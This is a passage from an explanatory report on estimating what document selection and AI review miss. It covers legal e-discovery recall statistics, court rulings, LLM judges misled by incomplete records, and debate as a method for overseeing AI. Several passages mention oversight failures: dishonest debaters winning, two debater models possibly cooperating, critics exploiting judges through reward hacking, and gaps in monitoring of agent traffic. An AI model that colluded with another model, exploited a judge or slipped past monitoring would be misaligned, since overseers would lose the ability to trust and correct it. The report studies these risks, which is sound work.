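An agent can name the right component without finding the evidence for it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 records of AI investigations from ten combinations of model and agent software. Many correct answers came with an incomplete account of how the fault had spread from one service to the next. In failed investigations, agents more often strayed from the parts of the system the fault had affected, or retrieved the decisive evidence but did not use it. A prototype that addresses these errors raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in further tests, so some of the failures seem avoidable without a better model.

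The newer benchmarks are designed to detect lucky answers. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) record the whole path from the cause to the visible symptom, whereas the original benchmark recorded only the cause. According to *DataTrace*, they found that a large share of the correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 faults and gives credit for both the answer and the key evidence an agent covers in each type of telemetry. An agent that guessed the right component from the metrics would lose credit if it never used key evidence in the logs.

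When an AI agent diagnoses a failure from logs, an engineer may act on its explanation as well as on the component it names. If the agent names the right database but gives the wrong cause, the engineer may restart the database and leave the fault in place.

A good overall score is also weak evidence that a method suits a particular system. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined three families of benchmarks with 11 subsystems and warned engineers against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. In Gopal and Krishnan's tests, the original *OpenRCA* agent solved 29 percent of the telecom failures but 11 percent of those in the market's first installation, with the same model and instructions.

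## How can a reviewer measure what was discarded?

A reviewer can estimate how much selection missed by reading a random sample of the discard set and using the number of relevant segments in it to estimate selection recall. If the sample contains none, relevant segments must be rare in the discard set, but it could still contain a decisive one. Lawyers have studied this problem the longest, because large lawsuits often involve more documents than anyone can read.

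### A search that found one document in five

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's search system STAIRS on nearly 40,000 documents that a company was using to defend itself in a lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers rated the retrieved documents and could have the searches revised as often as they liked. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

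The researchers measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, the searches had found 20 percent of the relevant documents. The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because 79 percent of the documents they received were relevant and they could not see the ones the searches had missed.

The missed documents were hard to count because less than 2 percent of the archive was relevant to most requests, so a random sample of the whole archive would have had to be very large. The researchers instead sampled from groups of documents that were likely to contain misses. If a search had required four terms, for example, one group consisted of documents with the first three but not the fourth. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains that four terms give 14 such groups. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside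 their own search results. The count left out any relevant documents outside the groups, so true recall may have been lower than 20 percent.

Most of the searches failed because people had used unexpected words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people involved tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". One technical system had five different names. The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing those names through the archive and stopped only because they ran out of time.

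Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, replied that such a result was normal for searches that return few irrelevant documents. In Medlars, a medical search service with human indexers, narrow searches found 19 percent of the relevant documents, and 80 percent of what they returned was relevant. Broad searches found 89 percent of the relevant documents, but only 20 percent of what they returned was relevant. Salton also objected that Blair and Maron recommended manual indexing without testing it. These are good reasons not to blame full-text search in particular, but they don't explain why lawyers who wanted to find 75 percent of the relevant documents were satisfied with 20 percent.

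Search has improved since 1985, so the figure of 20 percent is a poor guide to current systems, but recall is still hard to measure. Blair warns that an evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will find few of them and so report high recall.

### Technology-assisted review

Many lawyers now use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, predicts whether each document is relevant. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe the main versions. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for such reviews.) The process usually has five steps:

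1. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier learns from these examples. If the classifier is a language model, they can instead write a prompt that explains what counts as relevant.
2. The classifier scores the documents, and the software ranks them.
3. In continuous learning, people read from the top of the ranking and the classifier learns from their decisions as they go. In the older method, simple learning, training continues until the classifier's predictions agree well enough with experts' labels on a separate random sample.
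4. A stopping rule determines where the review ends. The documents below that point form the discard set.
5. People read a random sample of the discard set to estimate what the review missed.

Reviewers using continuous learning commonly stop when further reading turns up few relevant documents. If the last 1,000 documents included only three relevant ones, the next 1,000 may not be worth reading. But the classifier may have run out only of documents that resemble its examples. If 900 emails call an event an accident and 100 call it a difficulty, relevant emails could seem to run out after the first 900, while the other 100 remain unread.

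Another rule has people read documents at random before the review until they find ten relevant ones, which aren't used to train the classifier. The review then continues down the classifier's ranking until it has reached all ten. If it has covered a share *r* of all the relevant documents, the chance that it has reached all ten is *r*^10. For *r* = 0.74 this is about 5 percent, so the rule will stop below 74 percent recall about one time in twenty. The disadvantage is that people have to read about 1,000 documents to find the ten when 1 percent are relevant.

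Ahmadia and colleagues advise against treating a fixed recall, such as 75 or 80 percent, as sufficient in every case. A dispute over a few hundred pounds doesn't justify the same effort as one that could bankrupt a company.

### From a sample to an estimate of recall

The elusion rate is the share of the discard set that is relevant. Suppose that the discard set has *D* segments, and that a reviewer reads a random sample of *n* and finds *x* relevant ones. If selection kept *F* relevant segments, then

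elusion rate ≈ *x* / *n*

missed segments, *M* ≈ *D* × *x* / *n*

selection recall ≈ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For example, selection might keep 1,000 segments from an archive of 100,000, and 400 of those kept are relevant. The reviewer samples 3,000 of the 99,000 discarded segments and finds that six are relevant. The elusion rate is about 0.2 percent, so selection missed an estimated 198 relevant segments. Selection recall is therefore 400 / 598, or about 67 percent.

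Even an elusion rate of 0.2 percent can mean many missed passages relative to the selection, because the discard set is 99 times as large. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the common mistake of assuming that an elusion rate of 3 percent means a recall of 97 percent. Elusion is a percentage of the discarded documents, while recall is a percentage of the relevant ones. In their example, a million documents include 100,000 relevant ones, and an elusion rate of 5 percent corresponds to a recall of only 55 percent.

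Six finds are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of elusion rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 0.07 to 0.44 percent. At the lower limit, six or more finds would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper limit, six or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The interval corresponds to between 73 and 431 missed segments, and to a recall between 48 and 85 percent. Reporting only the 67 percent would make the estimate seem far more precise than 3,000 readings allow.

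The interval for recall also depends on what else the reviewer treats as known. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten relevant ones. They calculate a recall of 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. This calculation treats the 10,000 as exact, although it comes from an earlier sample. If the reviewer instead fixes the number of relevant documents found at about 6,700, the same range of missed documents gives an interval from 53 to 80 percent. The second calculation is usually easier to defend, because a reviewer can count the relevant documents found but not the total.

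### When the sample contains nothing relevant

If all 3,000 sampled segments are irrelevant, the estimated elusion rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a true elusion rate of *e*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains nothing relevant is about (1 − *e*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

*e* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

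If a reviewer reads a random sample of 3,000 discarded segments and finds none relevant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the relevant share, with 95 percent confidence. A discard set of 99,000 segments could therefore still contain about 99 relevant ones. Recall would then be at least about 80 percent if selection kept 400 relevant segments, but could be as low as 29 percent if it kept only 40.

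The sample is even less useful for finding one decisive segment. If selection discarded exactly one such segment, the sample has about a 3 percent chance (3,000 / 99,000) of containing it. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of relevant segments discarded.

| Relevant segments discarded | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
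| 1 | 3% | 94,050 |
| 10 | 26% | about 25,600 |
| 50 | 79% | about 5,800 |
| 99 | 95% | about 3,000 |

Sampling the discarded segments can show that relevant ones are rare, since a sample would probably include some if they were common, but it can't show that there are none. To be 95 percent sure of catching a single exclusivity clause, a lawyer would have to read 95 percent of the discarded segments, which removes most of the reason for selecting passages. Having the model read every discarded segment is more practical, although it may still fail to recognise the clause.

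Reviewers who know where misses are likely have a better chance of finding them if they read those segments in full. Suppose the 99,000 discarded segments include 2,000 from contract amendments, which often change a clause without repeating its words. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 61 of these. Even if all 61 were irrelevant, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 98 relevant ones among the 2,000. Reading all 2,000 takes less time than reading the random sample and leaves no sampling uncertainty about the amendments. The reviewer still needs a random sample of the other 97,000 segments, since the amendments provide no information about them.

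### What courts have accepted

American courts require a reasonable search that is proportionate to the case, and they have never set a general minimum for recall. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a court approved technology-assisted review for the first time. According to the legal software company Decover, the approved procedure included a random baseline of 2,399 documents, seven rounds of training and a final random sample of the discards. The size of the baseline is close to what the standard formula gives for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence:

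*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

Three courts in the same California district dealt with similar questions within about a week in the summer of 2026. In one case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company used a language model tool, Relativity's aiR, to make the final decisions about which documents were relevant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, but the judge refused because they had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. This is difficult to show without seeing the discarded documents, since an elusion estimate is one of the few things that could reveal such a deficiency.

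Two days later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, another judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. The two rulings may differ because of the facts of each case. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* points out that the LinkedIn decision sets no precedent and depends on that case's record, including an agreement between the parties about what they had to disclose.

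eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the much stricter terms that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* negotiated and the judge then ordered. Each side must disclose its prompts and sample the documents that the AI rejects, at 95 percent confidence with a margin of error of 2 points. The elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant, should not exceed 3 percent.

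That limit is less strict than it looks. In the archive of 100,000 segments, an elusion rate of 3 percent would mean 2,970 missed segments and a recall of only 12 percent. If less than 3 percent of an archive is relevant, a classifier could meet the limit by rejecting every document. The margin of error also doesn't determine the sample size by itself. The formula above gives 2,401 documents because it assumes that half of them are relevant, the safest assumption when nothing is known. If the parties assumed 3 percent, they would need only about 280. An agreement that specified a minimum recall, with a confidence interval, would better protect the side that receives the documents.

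### How much language model reviews find

The law firm Redgrave compared aiR with Relativity's older system, which uses continuous learning, on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling writes in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's own website, that the firm deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. On those 73, aiR had a recall of 87.7 percent and the older system 64.4 percent.

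*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argues that these two figures can't be compared. In the older process, a document counted as found only if junior lawyers also labelled it relevant. The aiR process had no such check. The table shows each system's recall, in percent, when both follow the same procedure.

| Procedure | aiR | Older system |
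|---|---|---|
| As published | 87.7 | 64.4 |
| Neither with a human check | 88 | 97.2 |
| Both with a human check | 59.5 | 64 |

The results for the older system show how selection recall and reading recall multiply. The system selected 97 percent of the relevant documents, and the junior lawyers recognised about 66 percent of those, which gives an overall recall of 64 percent. The lawyers had been given most of the missed documents but did not recognise them as relevant.

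The 97.2 percent figure is less impressive than it seems, because the older system selected 34,409 documents, or 76 percent of the archive. Judging by its recall and precision, aiR selected about 22 percent. Cormack and Grossman agree that lawyers would probably consider the larger selection too expensive to review. But they also found that a classifier trained on the junior lawyers' labels for only 2,000 documents was about as effective as aiR. They developed that method themselves, so independent tests would be useful. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the intervals are also wide, from 78 to 94 percent for aiR's published recall and from 52 to 75 percent for the older process's recall.

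Language models can also read only the documents that a conventional filter selects. In HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid GenAI and TAR Workflows* (2025), a vendor's account of its own work, a ranking reduced 748,612 documents to 54,380 before the language-model tool aiR read any. HaystackID claims a recall of 95.58 percent and a precision of 90 percent for the 27,976 documents it finally produced. If these figures cover the whole collection, the process missed about 1,160 relevant documents among the roughly 720,000 it discarded, an elusion rate of 0.16 percent. A sample of 2,400 discards would contain about four of them. Finding four would give a confidence interval for recall of about 89 to 99 percent, which is too wide to justify reporting recall to two decimal places.

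Some published recall figures leave out the discards. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers ran seven language model screenings of 1,131 records for a literature review. They measured recall against the 316 records that people had confirmed as eligible. But people had read the full text of only 859 records, so an eligible record among the other 272 could not count as a miss. The researchers call their measure "operational recall" for this reason.

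### Errors in labelling the sample

All these estimates assume that someone can recognise a relevant segment when it appears in the sample. In the Redgrave comparison, the junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the junior lawyers accepted.

Such disagreement is common. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which two professional reviews agreed on only 16 to 35 percent of the documents marked relevant in either one. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the judgments matched on 60 to 81 percent. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were much more consistent when they rated documents again, but that seems to be unusual.

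A labeller who overlooks relevant segments makes the elusion rate look lower than it is. If the labeller recognises only 66 percent of relevant segments, as the junior lawyers did, and finds none in the sample of 3,000, the upper limit on the elusion rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent, or from 99 missed segments to 150.

False alarms have the opposite effect, and they can be much larger when relevant segments are rare. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of irrelevant segments will flag about 30 in a clean sample of 3,000. Taken at face value, those flags would suggest 990 missed segments in a discard set that has none. If *h* is the share of relevant segments that the labeller recognises and *f* is the share of irrelevant ones that it wrongly flags, we can correct the estimate:

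elusion rate ≈ (share flagged − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With 1.2 percent flagged, *f* = 1 percent and *h* = 90 percent, the corrected elusion rate is about 0.22 percent. But if *f* is 1.2 percent, the corrected rate is zero. Nobody is likely to know *f* that precisely, so having a person check each of the 36 flagged segments is safer. A person should also read some of the unflagged segments, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the model missed.

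The labeller also needs to be independent of the selection. If a model wrongly rejects an amendment as unimportant, it will probably do so again when labelling the sample. Finding nothing relevant in the sample would then mainly show that the model is consistent. Human labellers can be influenced by the system's classifications, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that they first judge the sample without seeing them. The labellers then review their disagreements with the system and can change their minds, but they record every change. Without that record, the system would seem more accurate than it is if labellers tended to defer to it.

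### Planted items, second searches and outside records

When relevant segments are too rare for a random sample to catch, a reviewer can plant known relevant segments in the archive, run the selection and count how many of them it keeps. If it keeps 45 of 50, estimated selection recall is 90 percent, with a confidence interval from about 78 to 97 percent. By the rule of three, if selection keeps all 60 of 60 planted segments, it probably loses no more than 5 percent of segments like them.

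A test with planted segments assumes that they are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. A lawyer in Blair and Maron's study would probably have planted a memo about the "accident", which the search would have found, and would not have thought to plant the minutes that began "We all know why we're here". Real clauses from an earlier case are usually better than invented ones, provided the classifier wasn't trained on them. The reviewer should add them before the software converts and sorts the files, so that the test covers those steps too, and remove them afterwards.

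A second search can provide an estimate without any planting. This method is called capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one search finds *n*₁ relevant segments, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of them appear in both. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's results that the first also found, *m* / *n*₂, is an estimate of the first search's recall. Dividing *n*₁ by this recall gives the total number of relevant segments:

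*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two searches find 80 and 60 segments, with 48 in common, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they find 92 different segments, so about eight are still missing.

The estimate can be badly wrong if both searches miss the same kinds of segment. Suppose the archive also contains 100 relevant segments in wording that neither search detects. The searches will return the same results as before, so the formula will still give a total of 100. The reviewer will believe that the searches found 92 percent of the relevant segments when they found 46 percent. Two searches that specialise in different kinds of segment cause the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the total look too large. Combining very different methods helps, such as a model's search and a list of contracts from employees who remember signing them, but nobody can prove from the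 overlap alone that two searches are independent.

Random samples of single segments also can't measure how often selection loses a connection between passages, such as a liability cap and the schedule that removes it. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) used software to suggest links between passages in different documents. To find out what the software had missed, the researchers marked every link in about 10 percent of the material from two collections and found 102 links in one and 80 in the other. A contract reviewer could similarly choose ten contracts at random, read them in full with their amendments, and compare the results with those of the selective review.

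Reviewers can detect some omissions only by checking against a record that is independent of the selection. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this when they traced a random sample of messages to transcripts. A buyer's lawyers could pick 100 suppliers at random from the company's payment records and look for each supplier's contract. If 12 contracts are missing, then probably between 6 and 20 percent of all suppliers' contracts are missing. However, some suppliers may never have had a written contract, and the lawyers may have overlooked a contract that is in the file. They also won't find agreements through the payment records if nobody has paid anything under them yet.

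### Material that was never collected

A sample of the discard set covers only documents that entered the selection step. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn ran 25 search terms over its documents before giving any to aiR. The plaintiffs objected that this removed relevant documents, but the judge allowed it, partly because aiR would otherwise have had to process several terabytes. Berman and colleagues note that the judge cited the 2013 decision about hip implants, where keyword searches had an estimated recall of about 60 percent.

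If the search terms in such a case keep 70 percent of the relevant documents and the model finds 95 percent of those, overall recall is about 67 percent. A sample of the documents that the model rejected would indicate a recall of about 95 percent, because it could not include documents without the search terms. To avoid this overestimate, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a single random sample from the full collection when a review combines several methods.

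Even the full collection includes only what someone gathered. Employees may have discussed a contract by telephone or on private accounts, and software may have failed to extract any text from a poor scan. The order in *James v. Cerebras* requires the parties to list the types of document that the AI can't process and to explain how they will review them. Automated monitoring can have similar gaps. According to CNA, METR estimated in October 2026 that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents that OpenAI ran internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

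When a company is sold, the seller chooses which documents go into the data room. The buyer's lawyers could read every page and still miss a side letter the seller left out. Payment records might reveal the letter if money changed hands, or another document might mention it. Otherwise the lawyers have to ask the seller to confirm in writing that the data room is complete.

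## Can a judge who sees only selected passages tell that something is missing?

A judge can notice a gap only with some idea of what should be there. That idea can come from a checklist, a cross-reference in the text, or an opponent who has read the rest. Without such help, models and people both tend to accept what they receive, even when told it may be incomplete.

### Model judges with an incomplete record

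Some companies use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first model's answers. Suppose the first model quotes a notice period from a 2022 supply agreement, and the company has given the judge a list of which documents have replaced which. If nobody added the agreement's 2024 replacement to the list, the outdated agreement looks current to the judge.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the documents that define technical standards for the internet. For each of 48 RFCs that had been replaced by a newer RFC, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old one. The judge received the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs. They deleted sentences that mentioned the replacement, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement. In most conditions, the judge also received one line about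 the cited RFC from a record of replacements.

When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then randomly deleted half the replacements from the record, so that 24 outdated RFCs appeared as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught when the same incomplete record was presented in different ways.

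| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the "in force" record than with no record at all. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection of any kind. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped little. Labelling the record unverified or incomplete reversed most of the drop for three judges, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Deleting a second random set of replacements produced a similar drop, but half of them were the same as in the first set.

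The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct citations of older RFCs that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these without a record, to none with the "in force" record, and to eight again with the warning. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges simply switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. But even a careful judge would raise more false alarms after the warning, because it can't tell which lines of the record are wrong. If a record lists a share *c* of all replacements and contains no false ones, then

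odds of a replacement, given a silent record = odds before × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the texts alone make a replacement 90 percent likely, or odds of 9 to 1, but the record doesn't mention one. If the record lists half of all replacements, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, so the judge should still object. If it lists 99 percent of them, the probability falls to about 8 percent. The judges in the experiment had no figure for *c*, so trusting the record was not unreasonable. A company could estimate *c* from a sample and give it to the judge.

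When the judges also had the option of reporting that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other judges did so for three at most. Gemini, at least, could often recognise a conflict that it had not reported before.

This test was easier than judging from selected passages, because the judge always had the newer document. The two documents also tended to look alike, whereas a contract amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes. Without a record, Claude caught 30 of 33 outdated citations when the titles were nearly identical but only 7 of 15 when they differed.

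### Judges who have the full source

Model judges overlook omissions even when they have the full source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes had one fact removed, and others had one fact added or altered. The scores from eight judge designs ranked the correct note above its faulty version 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one had been removed, where chance is 50 percent. This matches the contrast that Fu and colleagues found between deleted and inserted lines.

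In practice a judge has only one version of the note. The best design that scored notes barely distinguished those with an omission from correct ones, flagging 8.3 percent of the former and 6.5 percent of the latter. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions, but it flagged 36.9 percent of them and 6.2 percent of the correct ones.

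The method also depends on having the transcript. A judge who has only selected clauses can't list what the other clauses contain. A judge with a checklist of usual terms would ask about a missing liability cap, but probably not about the exception for patient records in the booking contract.

Judges that are allowed to say the evidence is insufficient don't always do so. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had models check factual claims against supplied evidence, and the models could answer "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims whose evidence was labelled as conflicting, four judges called the claim supported or refuted 21 to 48 percent of the time, and they made the same mistake about as often when the evidence was insufficient. The labels come from an existing dataset and nobody has rechecked them, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

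### Do people look beyond what software flags?

Software that flags suspicious places can influence how people read the rest. A radiologist might look less closely at the parts of a mammogram the software left unmarked, so a tumour the software misses could be harder to catch than if there were no marks. Automated tests may affect programmers in the same way, because a pass can look like evidence that the code has no defects.

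In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automated tests reported, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. People readily found the reported defects, but they fixed only 28 of 71 unreported ones (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the unreported defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

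In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required tests, but much of this extra checking could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, and rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero, but people had to think of refunds before they could try it. Even when their checks exposed a defect, people sometimes failed to recognise it.

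A reported failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 unreported defects in tasks straight after a reported one, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference may be much smaller. Everyone in the experiment had automated tests, so it also can't show whether a passing result made people less careful than they would have been without tests.

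Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been right several times. Some did this deliberately, but one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI agents, reports that 52.3 percent of survey respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. It also reports that 42.1 percent said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These answers don't measure how many errors people miss.

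In the programming experiment, people were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. But when they rated their checking as more thorough than was usual for them, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have found the defect. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a lawyer which contracts they checked least thoroughly than by asking how sure they are of their conclusions.

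### Two selectors with opposite aims

Debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI in which two models read the whole text and argue for different answers, quoting short passages as evidence. A judge who hasn't read the text then decides which answer is right. The method relies on each model having a reason to look for what the other left out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate partly for questions that come with more material than a person can read. It argues that the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to one small point that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that 40 of the 1,024 contracts in an archive require consent, and Bob knows that the true number is 41. Alice must say how many of the 40 are in each half of the archive. Her total is wrong, so at least one of those numbers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split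 that half and give a number for each part, and so on. After ten divisions they disagree about a single contract, which the judge can read. The procedure saves the judge from reading the other 1,023 contracts, but Bob must have read them accurately.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random but only between the debaters' two claims in the debate. In a stricter version, where the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the dishonest debater, the honest debater won 74.4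 percent of the time.

The liars succeeded most often by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. A lawyer who can only quote clauses has the same difficulty proving that a contract has no exclusivity clause.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with text. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, and the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Each debate had three rounds, with arguments of up to 150 words. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. For comparison, the researchers had a single model argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage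 of questions that judges answered correctly.

| Judge | Question only | One advocate | Two opposed advocates | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 93 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |

The last figure for people is an estimate based on an earlier study. If it is about right, debate recovered nearly all the accuracy that human judges lost by not reading the story. Making the advocate models more persuasive raised the accuracy of model judges when there were two advocates and lowered it when there was one.

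When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the correct side had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. Debate can therefore fail in the same way as a search, because the judge may never see the decisive passage even though it is in the text. The marks on exact quotations prevented debaters from inventing evidence, but they did not show whether the next sentence in the story changed a quotation's meaning. The judge depended on the opponent to point that out.

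### Later tests of debate

Early reading-comprehension experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate helps. Some found no benefit when judges could read the story for a limited time, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported a benefit with human debaters and judges who couldn't read the story at all. It attributed this partly to longer debates and to the judges' freedom to ask questions. But Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who couldn't.

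Later results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advocates. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two opposed advocates and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, with one. Model judges may benefit less than people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people corrected their judgments through debate and weaker models did not, although the researchers caution that the task was simple and didn't require many steps of reasoning.

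*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in the other two, where the judge did much less of its own checking after the critic responded. A single independent criticism provided most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. A law firm could apply this by having a second lawyer or model, with access to the whole file, write one objection to each important conclusion.

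### When an opponent will supply the missing passage

An opponent can't reveal a passage it doesn't know about. In the story experiments, both debaters had the full text, which was short. In an archive of several million tokens, both would probably have to use a search. If they use the same one, they miss the same passages, and neither can quote them. Similarly, a buyer's lawyers can't point out that a side letter is missing from the data room if they don't know it exists.

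The opponent also has to gain from showing the passage. Suppose the judge must decide whether the booking company's liability for a failure at all 30 clinics is limited to £2 million or £60 million. The advocate for £60 million will quote the definition of "Incident", which makes each clinic's failure a separate incident. But neither advocate wants to mention Schedule 5, which removes the limit if patient records are lost, because it undermines both answers. The original proposal by Irving and colleagues reduces this problem by letting debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could argue that there may be no limit, but most experiments assign the answers in advance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that two capable models might also cooperate instead of opposing each other.

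Even so, an opponent has some reason to resist a one-sided account, unlike the AI analyst in the Hugging Face investigation, which adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

Finally, the passage has to fit into what the judge can read. Quoting a typical *ACORD* clause of 146 words in full would nearly fill a 150-word argument. Twelve distribution clauses of that length would take about 1,750 words, almost four times what each debater in the story experiment could write in three rounds. An advocate could instead describe the pattern and quote two examples, then leave the other side to deny it. Short word limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) acknowledges, though it found that limits of up to 150 words prevented critics from exploiting the judge.

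### What silence can reveal

If an opponent could easily disprove a claim were it false, but doesn't, its silence is evidence that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players see a photograph that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice might say a certain pixel is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, the judge can infer that she told the truth.

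Economists apply similar reasoning to sellers. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, cite a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom among the sources of the idea that readers should be sceptical of silence. Suppose a company is worth £1, £2, £3, £4 or £5 million, all equally likely, and the seller has documents that prove which. The seller can withhold the documents but can't forge them. The argument then runs as follows:

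1. If silence told the buyer nothing, a silent seller would be offered the average, £3 million. Sellers with companies worth £4 or £5 million would do better by showing their documents.
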